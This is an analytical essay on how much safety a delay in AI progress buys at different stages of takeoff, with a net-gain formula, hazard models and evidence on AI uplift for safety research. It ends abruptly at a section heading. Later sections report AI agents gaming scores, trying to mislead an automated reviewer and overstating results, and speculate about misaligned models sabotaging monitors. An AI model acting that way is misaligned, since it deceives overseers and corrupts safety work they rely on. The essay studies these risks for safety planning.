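# How much safety a delay in AI progress buys at different stages of takeoff

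## What a delay is and how its safety value is counted

A delay in AI progress is the calendar time by which a given level of AI capability arrives later than it otherwise would. People who want a delay usually hope that researchers will use the extra time to learn how to keep very capable AI systems under human control before anyone builds them. The safety value of a month of delay may depend a good deal on when it comes. Years before AI can take over AI research, safety researchers have only weak systems to study, though there is little danger while they do so. Close to that point, they have far better systems to study and to help with their research, but the danger is greater and rival developers have more reason to press on. Whether an early or a late month of delay does more to lower the risk of catastrophe became a practical question in 2026, when company heads began to call for slower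 development.

### Capability research, safety research and takeoff

The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, depend on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a company's compute among three competing uses. The first is serving customers. The second is capability research, which means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. The third is safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm and includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

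The line between capability and safety research is hard to draw, because a method that makes a model easier to direct often makes it more useful too. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how AI companies use their chips in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and concede that they have no crisp definition. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In their example of what a company might disclose under that rule, capability research takes 64 per cent of compute and all other research takes 4 per cent.

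AI models can increasingly do AI research. They write code and run experiments, so a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. *Takeoff* is the period when AI's contribution to AI research sharply speeds up progress. The *automation threshold* is the point at which AI can do essentially all AI research without humans.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides takeoff into milestones that Gan and others have adopted. The first is the Automated Coder (AC), which can do all of a company's coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as AI that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using for coding. An AC may still lack "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best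 human researcher in taste, and can therefore fully automate AI research, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). SAR is in effect the forecasters' name for the automation threshold. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

Gan adopts the group's estimate that getting from AC to TED-AI takes 18 months at full speed. That period may start soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. They relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, from which they calculated that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.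 If they are right, much of the early stage has already passed, and an early delay and a late one would fall quite close together in time.

### Stopping work, slowing work and arriving later

A *pause* stops some defined part of frontier AI development for a period. *Pacing* means running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Leicht (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describing pacing as choosing how fast to go. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he asked for slower progress but said he did not mean a halt to training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

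*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" more broadly, for any measure that moderates when developers reach a specified level of capability, including a pause. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates what companies do, which is pause or pace, from the delay that may or may not result.

Delaying one part of AI development often delays dangerous capabilities by less than one would expect. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while continuing its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought the true figure was a little higher. The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks because researchers kept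 looking for better methods in the meantime, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

A waiting period is a required gap between training a model and using it to improve later models. It doesn't stop any research, but Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period applied throughout takeoff would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. A waiting period can therefore delay AI more than a measure that halts a training run for three times as long. Because the same measure can delay two milestones by different amounts, the length of a delay means little unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to.

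When a company slows its work by a fixed factor, the delay depends on both the factor and how long the slowdown lasts. A company that works at half speed for six months ends up three months behind, while one that does so for a year ends up six months behind. The share of chips that a company gives up does not translate directly into lost speed. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, in which case a company must give up three quarters of its research compute to halve its speed. The delay calculation also assumes that the company moves no faster after the slowdown than it would have otherwise. That may be wrong, since chips and ideas can accumulate unused during a slowdown (an *overhang*) and help the company make up lost time.

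### What an early delay gains and what catch-up takes back

Catch-up does more harm than the shorter delay suggests, because the lost time comes from a later stage, when safety research is more productive. Suppose AI would normally reach the automation threshold in 36 months. The first 24 months are an early stage, and the last 12 are a late stage in which safety researchers get three times as much done per month. If companies pause for six months during the early stage, it lasts 30 months. If they then catch up by getting through the late stage in 9 months instead of 12, they reach the threshold at month 39, three months late instead of six.

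One unit is the amount of safety work done in a month of the early stage. Without the pause, researchers do 24 units in the early stage and 36 in the late stage, for a total of 60. With the pause, they do 30 and 27, for a total of 57. The pause therefore delays the threshold by three months but reduces total safety work by 3 units.

The general version needs four symbols:

- $D$ is the length of the early delay, in months.
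- $a_e$ is the early *safety yield*, the safety progress that researchers make in one calendar month of the early stage.
- $a_l$ is the late safety yield, the same quantity for a month near the automation threshold.
- $r$ is the *retained share*, the fraction of the early delay that is still left when AI reaches the threshold.

The delay adds $D$ months of safety work at the early yield. Catch-up then removes $(1-r)D$ months at the late yield. Hence

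$$\text{net gain} = D\,[\,a_e - (1-r)\,a_l\,].$$

In the example this comes to $6 \times [1 - 0.5 \times 3] = -3$, as before.

If $r = 1$, the whole delay survives and the gain is $D a_e$.

If $r = 0$, the threshold arrives on its original date and the gain is $D(a_e - a_l)$, which is negative when late months are more productive than early ones.

In between, the early delay breaks even at $r = 1 - a_e/a_l$. Two thirds of the delay must survive if a late month is worth three early ones, and nine tenths if it is worth ten.

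A positive result means only that an early delay is better than none. The same $D$ months could instead come just before the threshold, when catch-up would have little time to shorten the delay, and they would then yield $D a_l$. The early delay is better than this late one only if $a_e > (2-r)\,a_l$, so even with perfect retention, an early month must be more productive than a late one. Anyone who favours an early delay but accepts that late months are worth more therefore needs another argument, for instance that companies will never agree to a late delay, or that an early delay makes a late one more likely.

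The formula omits some factors that can change the sign of the net gain. It assumes that all of the catch-up happens in the late stage. If companies make up the time sooner, while the yield is still $a_e$, the net gain is $rDa_e$, which cannot be negative.

The early yield should also count only work that still applies to later, stronger models. This is why Amodei dismisses the slowdown proposals of 2023. He writes that the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?", and he compares alignment work on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the formula's terms, he puts the 2023 yield close to zero. He thinks an extra year or two now, with current models to study, could greatly reduce the risk.

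How much safety a pause buys also depends on what people do during it. A company that stops capability research can give the freed chips to its safety researchers or use them to serve customers. In Gan's numerical scenario, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual if the freed chips go to safety research, and half as fast as usual if all of the company's chips go to customers. Two pauses of the same length that start at the same time can therefore differ by a factor of about four in how much safety knowledge they produce.

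### From safety progress to the risk of catastrophe

Safety progress matters because it prevents catastrophes, so the units above need to be converted into risk. Gan does this with a *hazard*, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard $H$ of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe in that year is $1 - e^{-H}$, or about 11 per cent. Safety knowledge multiplies the hazard by a fraction, and we can think of a unit of progress as the amount that halves it.

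Halving the hazard reduces the probability of catastrophe by different amounts depending on the starting probability. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, that probability is 75 per cent over a full-speed takeoff. Halving the hazard throughout lowers it to 50 per cent, and halving it again lowers it to 29. If the starting probability is 10 per cent, the upper end of the median answers that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers, the first halving lowers it by only about five percentage points. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Any estimate of how many percentage points a month of delay removes therefore rests on somebody's judgement of both that amount and the starting probability.

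Safety knowledge also protects only against dangers that arise after it is gained. The net-gain formula adds up the safety work done before the threshold, regardless of when it was ready. This simplification is reasonable if most of the danger comes late, as it does in Gan's scenario, where three quarters of the cumulative hazard of a full-speed takeoff falls in roughly the last three months before TED-AI. If models are already dangerous well before then, the formula undervalues early safety work.

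Waiting has dangers of its own. Gan borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and *step hazard*, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up every month, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A pause suspends step hazard, but state hazard continues because existing models remain in use. Pacing spreads the same steps over more months, so step hazard stays the same and state hazard increases.

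In this risk model, slowing down without any safety progress makes catastrophe more likely. A month of waiting reduces overall risk only if the knowledge gained during it lowers the risk from later development by more than the current AI adds in that month. Waiting adds little risk when the AI is weak but may add a lot when it is close to TED-AI, which counts against a late delay even if safety research is most productive then.

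None of the quantities in the formula has an agreed value. Whether a late month yields more than an early one depends on how much safety researchers gain from stronger models, both as objects of study and as assistants, and on whether the same models speed up capability research even more. The retained share depends on how much companies can store up during a pause and how quickly they can use it. The formula also leaves out rivals. A developer that uses up its lead on an early delay may have none left for a late one, and a competitor may reach the threshold first. A plan to go fast now and slow down near the threshold works only if someone with the power to act recognises that moment before it passes.

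## Why a month near the automation threshold might buy more safety

People who write about the timing of a slowdown often say that a month of delay buys more safety near the automation threshold than it would years earlier. The simplest reason is that researchers can by then experiment on the dangerous kind of system, or something close to it. Years earlier, they have to guess how it will be built and how it might go wrong. Near the threshold, they can test whether a model deceives its supervisors, change how they train it and test again.

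*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs, from the outside, the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy at the time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Its two writers don't fully accept the case, but they suggest that most of the useful safety work might happen during takeoff. They also expect developers to use each generation of models to make the next one safe. That works best when successive models are close in capability, so a delay that ended in a sudden jump would lose some of the benefit.

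Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), points out that researchers with access to the dangerous model may be able to reproduce a failure, such as deception, on demand and still not know how to fix it. A rushed fix might only make the model better at avoiding detection. If the whole design turns out to be wrong, nobody will have time to start again.

Researchers who start later also know better what to work on. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the handicap of starting early "nearsightedness". People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach. They may also do work that others would have done anyway, or that later tools would have made much easier. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.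 But he was looking 25 to 35 years ahead. If the early and late stages are only a year or two apart, the handicap should be much milder, because today's models are a better guide to next year's than the models of 2014 were to today's.

AI can do part of the safety work itself, and stronger models can do more of it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, points out that once a model can do a job, an organisation can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone. A late month could therefore contain far more safety research than an early one, although the same models also speed up capability research.

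Someone still has to tell good research from bad. The optimistic argument in the reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy is that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that fairly narrow AI can do the research. One commenter on that post sees no workable way to evaluate an AI once it is smarter than its evaluators. Both could be right at different times. If so, a month of delay would add the most safety while models are strong enough to help and people can still check their work, and that benefit might already be falling by the time AI reaches the automation threshold.

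Near the end, more researchers also work on safety, and governments and companies take the danger more seriously. An extra month then gives this whole larger field another month to work. Each newcomer contributes less to a crowded field because others have already taken the best projects, but this matters much less for valuing a delay than for choosing a career.

Some safety work can't begin until a particular model exists. The developer has to test that model, fix the problems the tests reveal, and perhaps retrain it or restrict its use. This work takes time and money and may make the model less useful. Safety researchers call the combined burden the *alignment tax*. A developer can use a spare month just before release for this work, but couldn't have used one three years earlier, before the model existed.

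Together, these are good reasons to expect late months to be worth more. It is unclear how much more, even for a single kind of work. Part of the advantage also depends on people knowing that the threshold is near, since that belief is largely why developers will accept a higher alignment tax and governments will act. If they don't realise it, a late month still offers strong models to study but loses much of its other value.

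### Losing a year now to gain half a year later

If months near the automation threshold are worth enough, speeding up AI today could in principle improve safety. The AI safety company Conjecture rejected that idea in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It wrote that anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance that unaligned AGI leads to catastrophe should consider speeding up public progress towards AGI "obviously bad".

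The reply on AI safety forums was that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Investors take time to commit more money, chips take time to improve and engineers take time to train. Making AI look a year more advanced today might therefore bring the threshold forward by only half a year. Safety researchers would lose a year of early time and get back half a year of late time, so they would break even if late years were twice as useful as early ones.

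The net-gain formula gives the same answer. A speed-up is a negative delay, so $D = -12$ months, and half of it survives to the threshold, so $r = 0.5$:

$$\text{net gain} = -12\,[\,a_e - 0.5\,a_l\,] = 6a_l - 12a_e$$

The speed-up leaves total safety work unchanged when $a_l = 2a_e$, meaning late months are worth twice as much as early ones. It increases the total if late months are worth more than that and reduces it if they are worth less.

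The same arithmetic applies to an early pause, with the signs reversed. A commenter on the 2023 reconstruction guesses that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as better hardware, and concludes that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later. That again means a retained share of one half and a break-even ratio of two. Another commenter thinks a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much to alignment research as a month before it. If both guesses are right, a six-month early pause adds 6 units of safety work and catch-up removes 30. With a net loss of 24 units, speeding up starts to look like the safer policy.

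The tenfold figure needs careful interpretation because a typical piece of early work may be worth much less than the average. The forum reply to Conjecture also used the figure, estimating that most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe, though it said the average difference was smaller. It concluded that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance by 2023.

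Ord helps explain how the average can be so different. He thinks that early work which helps the field grow, or points it in a better direction, could be worth ten times as much as later work. Suppose nine tenths of early labour goes into specific research worth a tenth of what it would be worth later, and the remaining tenth goes into growing the field, which is worth ten times as much as later research. An average early month is then worth $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.09$ late months, even though most early work is worth only a tenth as much as late work. The split is arbitrary, but it shows why we can't use a judgement about most projects as $a_l/a_e$ in the formula.

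Byrnes's more basic objection to hurrying is that bringing the dangerous period forward is like putting every safety researcher to sleep for some years and then waking them to do the late work. Otherwise, they could have worked through those years and done the late work too. This is the case $r = 1$ in the formula.

The argument fails if a slower early stage makes the late stage shorter. The reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy gives reasons to expect this, such as a growing overhang of chips. Byrnes replies that such forecasts require guessing which obstacles developers will hit in which order, and he doesn't expect a shortage of compute to hold back a fast takeoff anyway. A commenter on the reconstruction adds that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

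### Early work that AI might do later instead

Some safety work takes years no matter how many people do it, which gives early months a value that late ones may lack. But this is a much weaker reason to value early months if AI near the threshold could do the same work in a few weeks. So it makes sense to ask whether AI labour could replace each kind of early work.

Byrnes's leading example is conceptual research, which tries to clear up basic confusions about what a safe AI would be. Each insight depends on earlier ones, so adding people doesn't speed it up much. Ord calls this property serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey can be built only after the one below. He is less certain about this reason for early work than about his others, because the business examples he knows of suggest that such work needs a head start of a couple of years at most.

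AI could shorten that further, since a model can work through a long chain of reasoning much faster than a person. But it would have to be good at research with few clear signs of success. A commenter on Byrnes's post worries that developers will automate whatever alignment research is easiest to automate and neglect the central problems. People would also need time to understand the conclusions before relying on them. Because of these limits, there is still a case for early conceptual work, though AI labour weakens it.

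Training researchers early looks easier to replace. Byrnes notes that a field that expands quickly ends up hiring people with less relevant knowledge, who then need training. Teaching and recruiting people early avoids this problem, but so would using AI workers, if Forethought is right about how easily organisations could multiply them. People who can direct AI researchers and spot their mistakes would still be scarce, and they need experience that nobody can acquire in a month.

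Growth in the field can still noticeably change the value of an early delay. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. In the earlier example, a six-month early pause loses 3 units of safety work after catch-up. The pause also makes the field about four and a half months older on average at each point in the late stage. If the field grows at those rates and its output grows in line with its size, it does 1.0 to 2.4 more units of work in that stage, which recovers between a third and four fifths of the loss. Growth would recover less if AI were doing most of the research by then.

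Ord expected much more from growth, suggesting that an hour of early movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work. He was thinking in decades, and in 2014 he advised concentrating on growth and direction for the next ten years and on specific research after that. If the threshold is a year or so away, then by his reasoning growth has little time left to produce that later work.

Institutions are harder to replace with AI labour. A model can draft a law or a treaty overnight, but legislators still have to pass the law and governments have to agree on the treaty. Byrnes expects broad agreement on counterintuitive ideas to take years, even when the research behind them has gone well. However, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* points out that regulation usually responds to things that have already happened. Governments may do little with an early month because the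 danger isn't visible yet, and then find a late month too short to finish anything. Early institutional work is most useful when it prepares powers and procedures that officials can use quickly later, such as the right to inspect a company's models.

Much security work has to be finished before the dangerous model exists. If thieves copy a model, its developer can't get the copy back, so protection that arrives a month late may be useless. AI can find and repair weaknesses in software, perhaps better than people can, but it can't speed up the construction of a secure data centre nearly as much, or give a company years of experience with its own staff. A late delay could allow time for some of this work only if the developer postponed training the model, because a trained model can be stolen before it is released.

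Early research can also influence which kind of AI developers build. Byrnes argues that once one route to AGI is well known and nearly complete, developers who take another route will struggle to catch up in a race, even if theirs is safer. AI labour might make it easier to rebuild from scratch near the threshold, but developers who did so would still fall behind their rivals. Early research probably had more influence over the choice of approach in 2023 than it does now, because companies have since committed enormous sums to the current one.

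All of these replacements assume that people can trust the AI doing the work. A deceptive model could mislead its developers through the safety research they asked it for. Developers need ways to check an AI's research before they rely on it, so they can't leave the development of those checks entirely to the same AI. I think this is the best reason to value the months before the threshold, but it favours the last few, when there are models good enough to test the checks on.

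### Scenarios with a later threshold

Forethought considers the related question of whether people who want to reduce risk should focus on scenarios where the threshold comes soon. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The usual argument for focusing on 2027 is that fewer people are prepared for it and the risk of an AI takeover is greater, so each contribution matters more. Forethought replies that later dates give the field more time to build up money, researchers and understanding, and more opportunity to pay for AI labour during a slower takeoff.

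Forethought's two estimators value a future without an AI takeover 30 to 50 per cent more if the automation threshold comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because they see less risk of a few people seizing power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage the larger cut, but funders probably can't, because large sums take time to spend well. It describes the numbers as rough and says estimates made on another day could have favoured 2027.

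Only part of this applies to a deliberate delay. Forethought expects a slower takeoff in the later scenarios partly because a late threshold would be a sign that AI is hard to improve. Delaying AI doesn't make it harder to improve, so takeoff could still be fast if companies postponed the threshold from 2027 to 2035. A deliberate delay would still provide the extra years for research and recruitment.

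### Slowing down now and more later

AI developers could slow down both early and late. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A post that year on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence responded that its author would slow AI down immediately "and then later slow down even more". Ideally, developers would pause to test and reflect, build a slightly larger model, and then pause again, repeating this until they reach transformative AI.

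The author called 2023 a "golden age for alignment work" because models had become good enough for useful experiments. Amodei later judged the same models much more harshly, comparing work on them to experiments on bacteria. He now makes a claim similar to the author's about the models of 2026, and someone may well make it again about those of 2027. This pattern fits a safety yield that keeps rising as models improve, but it is also a reason to doubt anyone who says the worthwhile period has only just begun.

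Even so, the Planned Obsolescence post argued that the most important time to pause would be just before training a model that could make humans obsolete, and that this pause should last as long as alignment required. In its view, an early pause would be valuable mostly as preparation, if people used it to agree on binding standards and on tests that could show when the dangerous moment had come.

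This argument for early delay is separate from any claim about how much safety work the early delay itself produces. In the running example, a six-month pause just before the threshold would add about 18 units of safety work, while the early pause loses 3. The early pause therefore increases the expected total if it raises the chance of the late pause by more than about 17 percentage points. But it could also lower that chance. The author feared that companies might go straight back to building stronger models after six months, leaving the public thinking the pause had been for show.

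## Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research

Much of the case for a late delay depends on AI making safety researchers more productive. The same AI will also make capability researchers more productive, perhaps by a larger factor. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI tools speed up a kind of work. Suppose uplift is ten for capability research and two for safety research. Capability progress that used to take ten months then takes one. Safety researchers used to get ten months' worth of work done during that progress, and now they get two months' worth done. So even though they work faster, they have done less by the time the dangerous models arrive.

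### Why capabilities research may gain more

AI companies teach models many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can run the program or check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it works less well when success is slow or hard to judge, as in deciding what to research next.

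In a lot of capabilities research, researchers change how they train a model, test it on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) and keep the change if the score improves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research has no equivalent test. Alignment researchers need to know whether a powerful model will act harmfully once it is in use, and they can't safely find out by giving it the opportunity. Instead, they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful model. People often make mistakes in this judgement, so they can't reliably train an AI to make it well.

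Some alignment experiments also take much longer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that certain failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many such runs. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

Much safety work is ordinary engineering. Safety researchers write code, build test environments and search model outputs for misbehaviour, and an AI that does these jobs for a capability team can also do them for a safety team. Capability research is also limited by compute. Testing a new method at full scale takes a great deal of it, however quickly an AI can write the code, while many safety experiments run on small models.

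### What agents can do when there is a score to improve

AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) have done very well at both safety and capabilities research when their work can be clearly scored. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each of the company's new models has to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

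METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring uplift, because people did the work with AI help. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This gain comes from switching to a newer model, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

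Alignment researchers have had similar success on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings.

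That high score partly reflects the particular models and data the agents worked with. Their best method scored 0.94 when researchers applied it to mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' technical report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also describes a test of one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The method improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

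Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of alignment work, covering ten known failures that included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

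In the same study, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A more informative result is that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. Agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

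One of the study's smaller experiments looks more like the work developers would want from AI near the automation threshold. Claude Sonnet 5 created alignment training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests a model can do useful alignment work on its successor, at least for failures people already know how to measure.

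### Where agents still fall short

Even when progress can be scored, AI struggles with research that calls for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. After adjusting for how long training took, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

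Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of using AI.

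Agents had even more trouble when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days, chip time and $3,000 of model usage to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

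The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the questions. Two papers are also a very small sample, although repeating one test with a different model produced nearly all of the same problems.

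Those experiments used models from mid-2026, and newer ones are better. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 AI research tasks. Each task is scored by how much an agent closes the gap between a working solution and the best conceivable score. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 24.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, but no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pretraining tasks. These results show that AI is still bad at some capabilities research, even when it has a score to aim for. They don't mean that AI can do only 30 per cent of the work, because some of the gap may be impossible to close.

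The weakness may hurt safety research more. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without just exploiting flaws in the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, asked models to design evaluations for METR. METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) likewise found that people still play a pivotal part in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Capability researchers need tests too, but it is easier to test whether a program runs faster than whether a model would deceive its developers.

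None of these experiments directly compares uplift in safety research with uplift in capability research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and the poll doesn't separate the two kinds of research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that AI helps most with work that is easy to measure. Capability research probably gains more because it contains more of that work.

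### Why people still have to check the work

A misaligned model that does safety research might leave a flaw in a monitoring system, or produce evidence that an unsafe successor is safe. A developer who relied on that evidence would be worse off than one who had done less research and knew it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could mislead its developers even without trying to. If people reward research that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will be the ones they are least likely to notice. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. And because copies of a model share their training, ten studies by those copies that agree may be much weaker evidence than ten by independent teams. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a very powerful model is safe may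 deploy it before that happens.

Current AI agents sometimes cheat when they do safety research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plans. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating. This is reassuring about research with fixed rules and hidden tests, though the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The cheating monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some blind spots.

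More AI reviewers would help if they could find the problems themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested whether agents could find results that came from gaming the measure of success, and found that they weren't good enough at it. Human review has similarly become a bottleneck for code at Anthropic, because Claude writes so much of it. A capability team can sometimes accept code it doesn't fully understand if the resulting model does better on a hidden test. This is much riskier for a safety team, because the test itself may be wrong.

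Better methods could reduce the need for human checking. Anthropic hopes progress on weak-to-strong supervision will make it possible to train AI to evaluate research that has no clear score. Developers could also give safety work to a slightly older model they have had longer to test, as in the Sonnet 5 experiment. Until such methods work reliably, the supply of skilled reviewers will limit how much AI-generated safety research anyone can use.

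### How the slow part of the work limits uplift

*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, shows how much a bottleneck matters. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest unchanged, total uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A safety project that takes 100 hours without AI would take 46 if AI sped up 60 per cent of the work tenfold and didn't help with the rest. The first part would fall from 60 hours to 6, and the second would still take 40. The overall speedup would be 100/46, or about 2.2. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2.5, because the 40 hours would remain.

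Checking adds to those hours. If people need 15 hours to check what the AI did, the project takes 61 hours and uplift falls to 1.6. If they need 54, using AI saves no time at all. Giving AI more kinds of work to do has a much larger effect than making it faster at the same ones:

| Work that AI speeds up tenfold | Hours needed | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60 per cent, with 15 hours of checking | 61 | 1.6 |
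| 60 per cent, no checking | 46 | 2.2 |
| 80 per cent, no checking | 28 | 3.6 |
| 90 per cent, no checking | 19 | 5.3 |

These percentages are illustrative, but they help in assessing the claim that one late month is worth ten early ones. AI assistance alone can't produce a tenfold uplift unless it speeds up more than 90 per cent of safety work. Otherwise, some of the advantage has to come from better models to study or more people in the field. With an uplift of 2.2 and no other advantage, an early pause would increase total safety work if at least about 54 per cent of the delay remained at the threshold.

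The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they might do more of whatever AI does well, and many cheap experiments might make up for some lack of judgement, as Anthropic suggests. Output could then grow by more than 2.2 times. But if the 40 per cent that researchers neglect includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to use, that decision could remain as uncertain as before, even with much more output.

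### What a pause does to the imbalance

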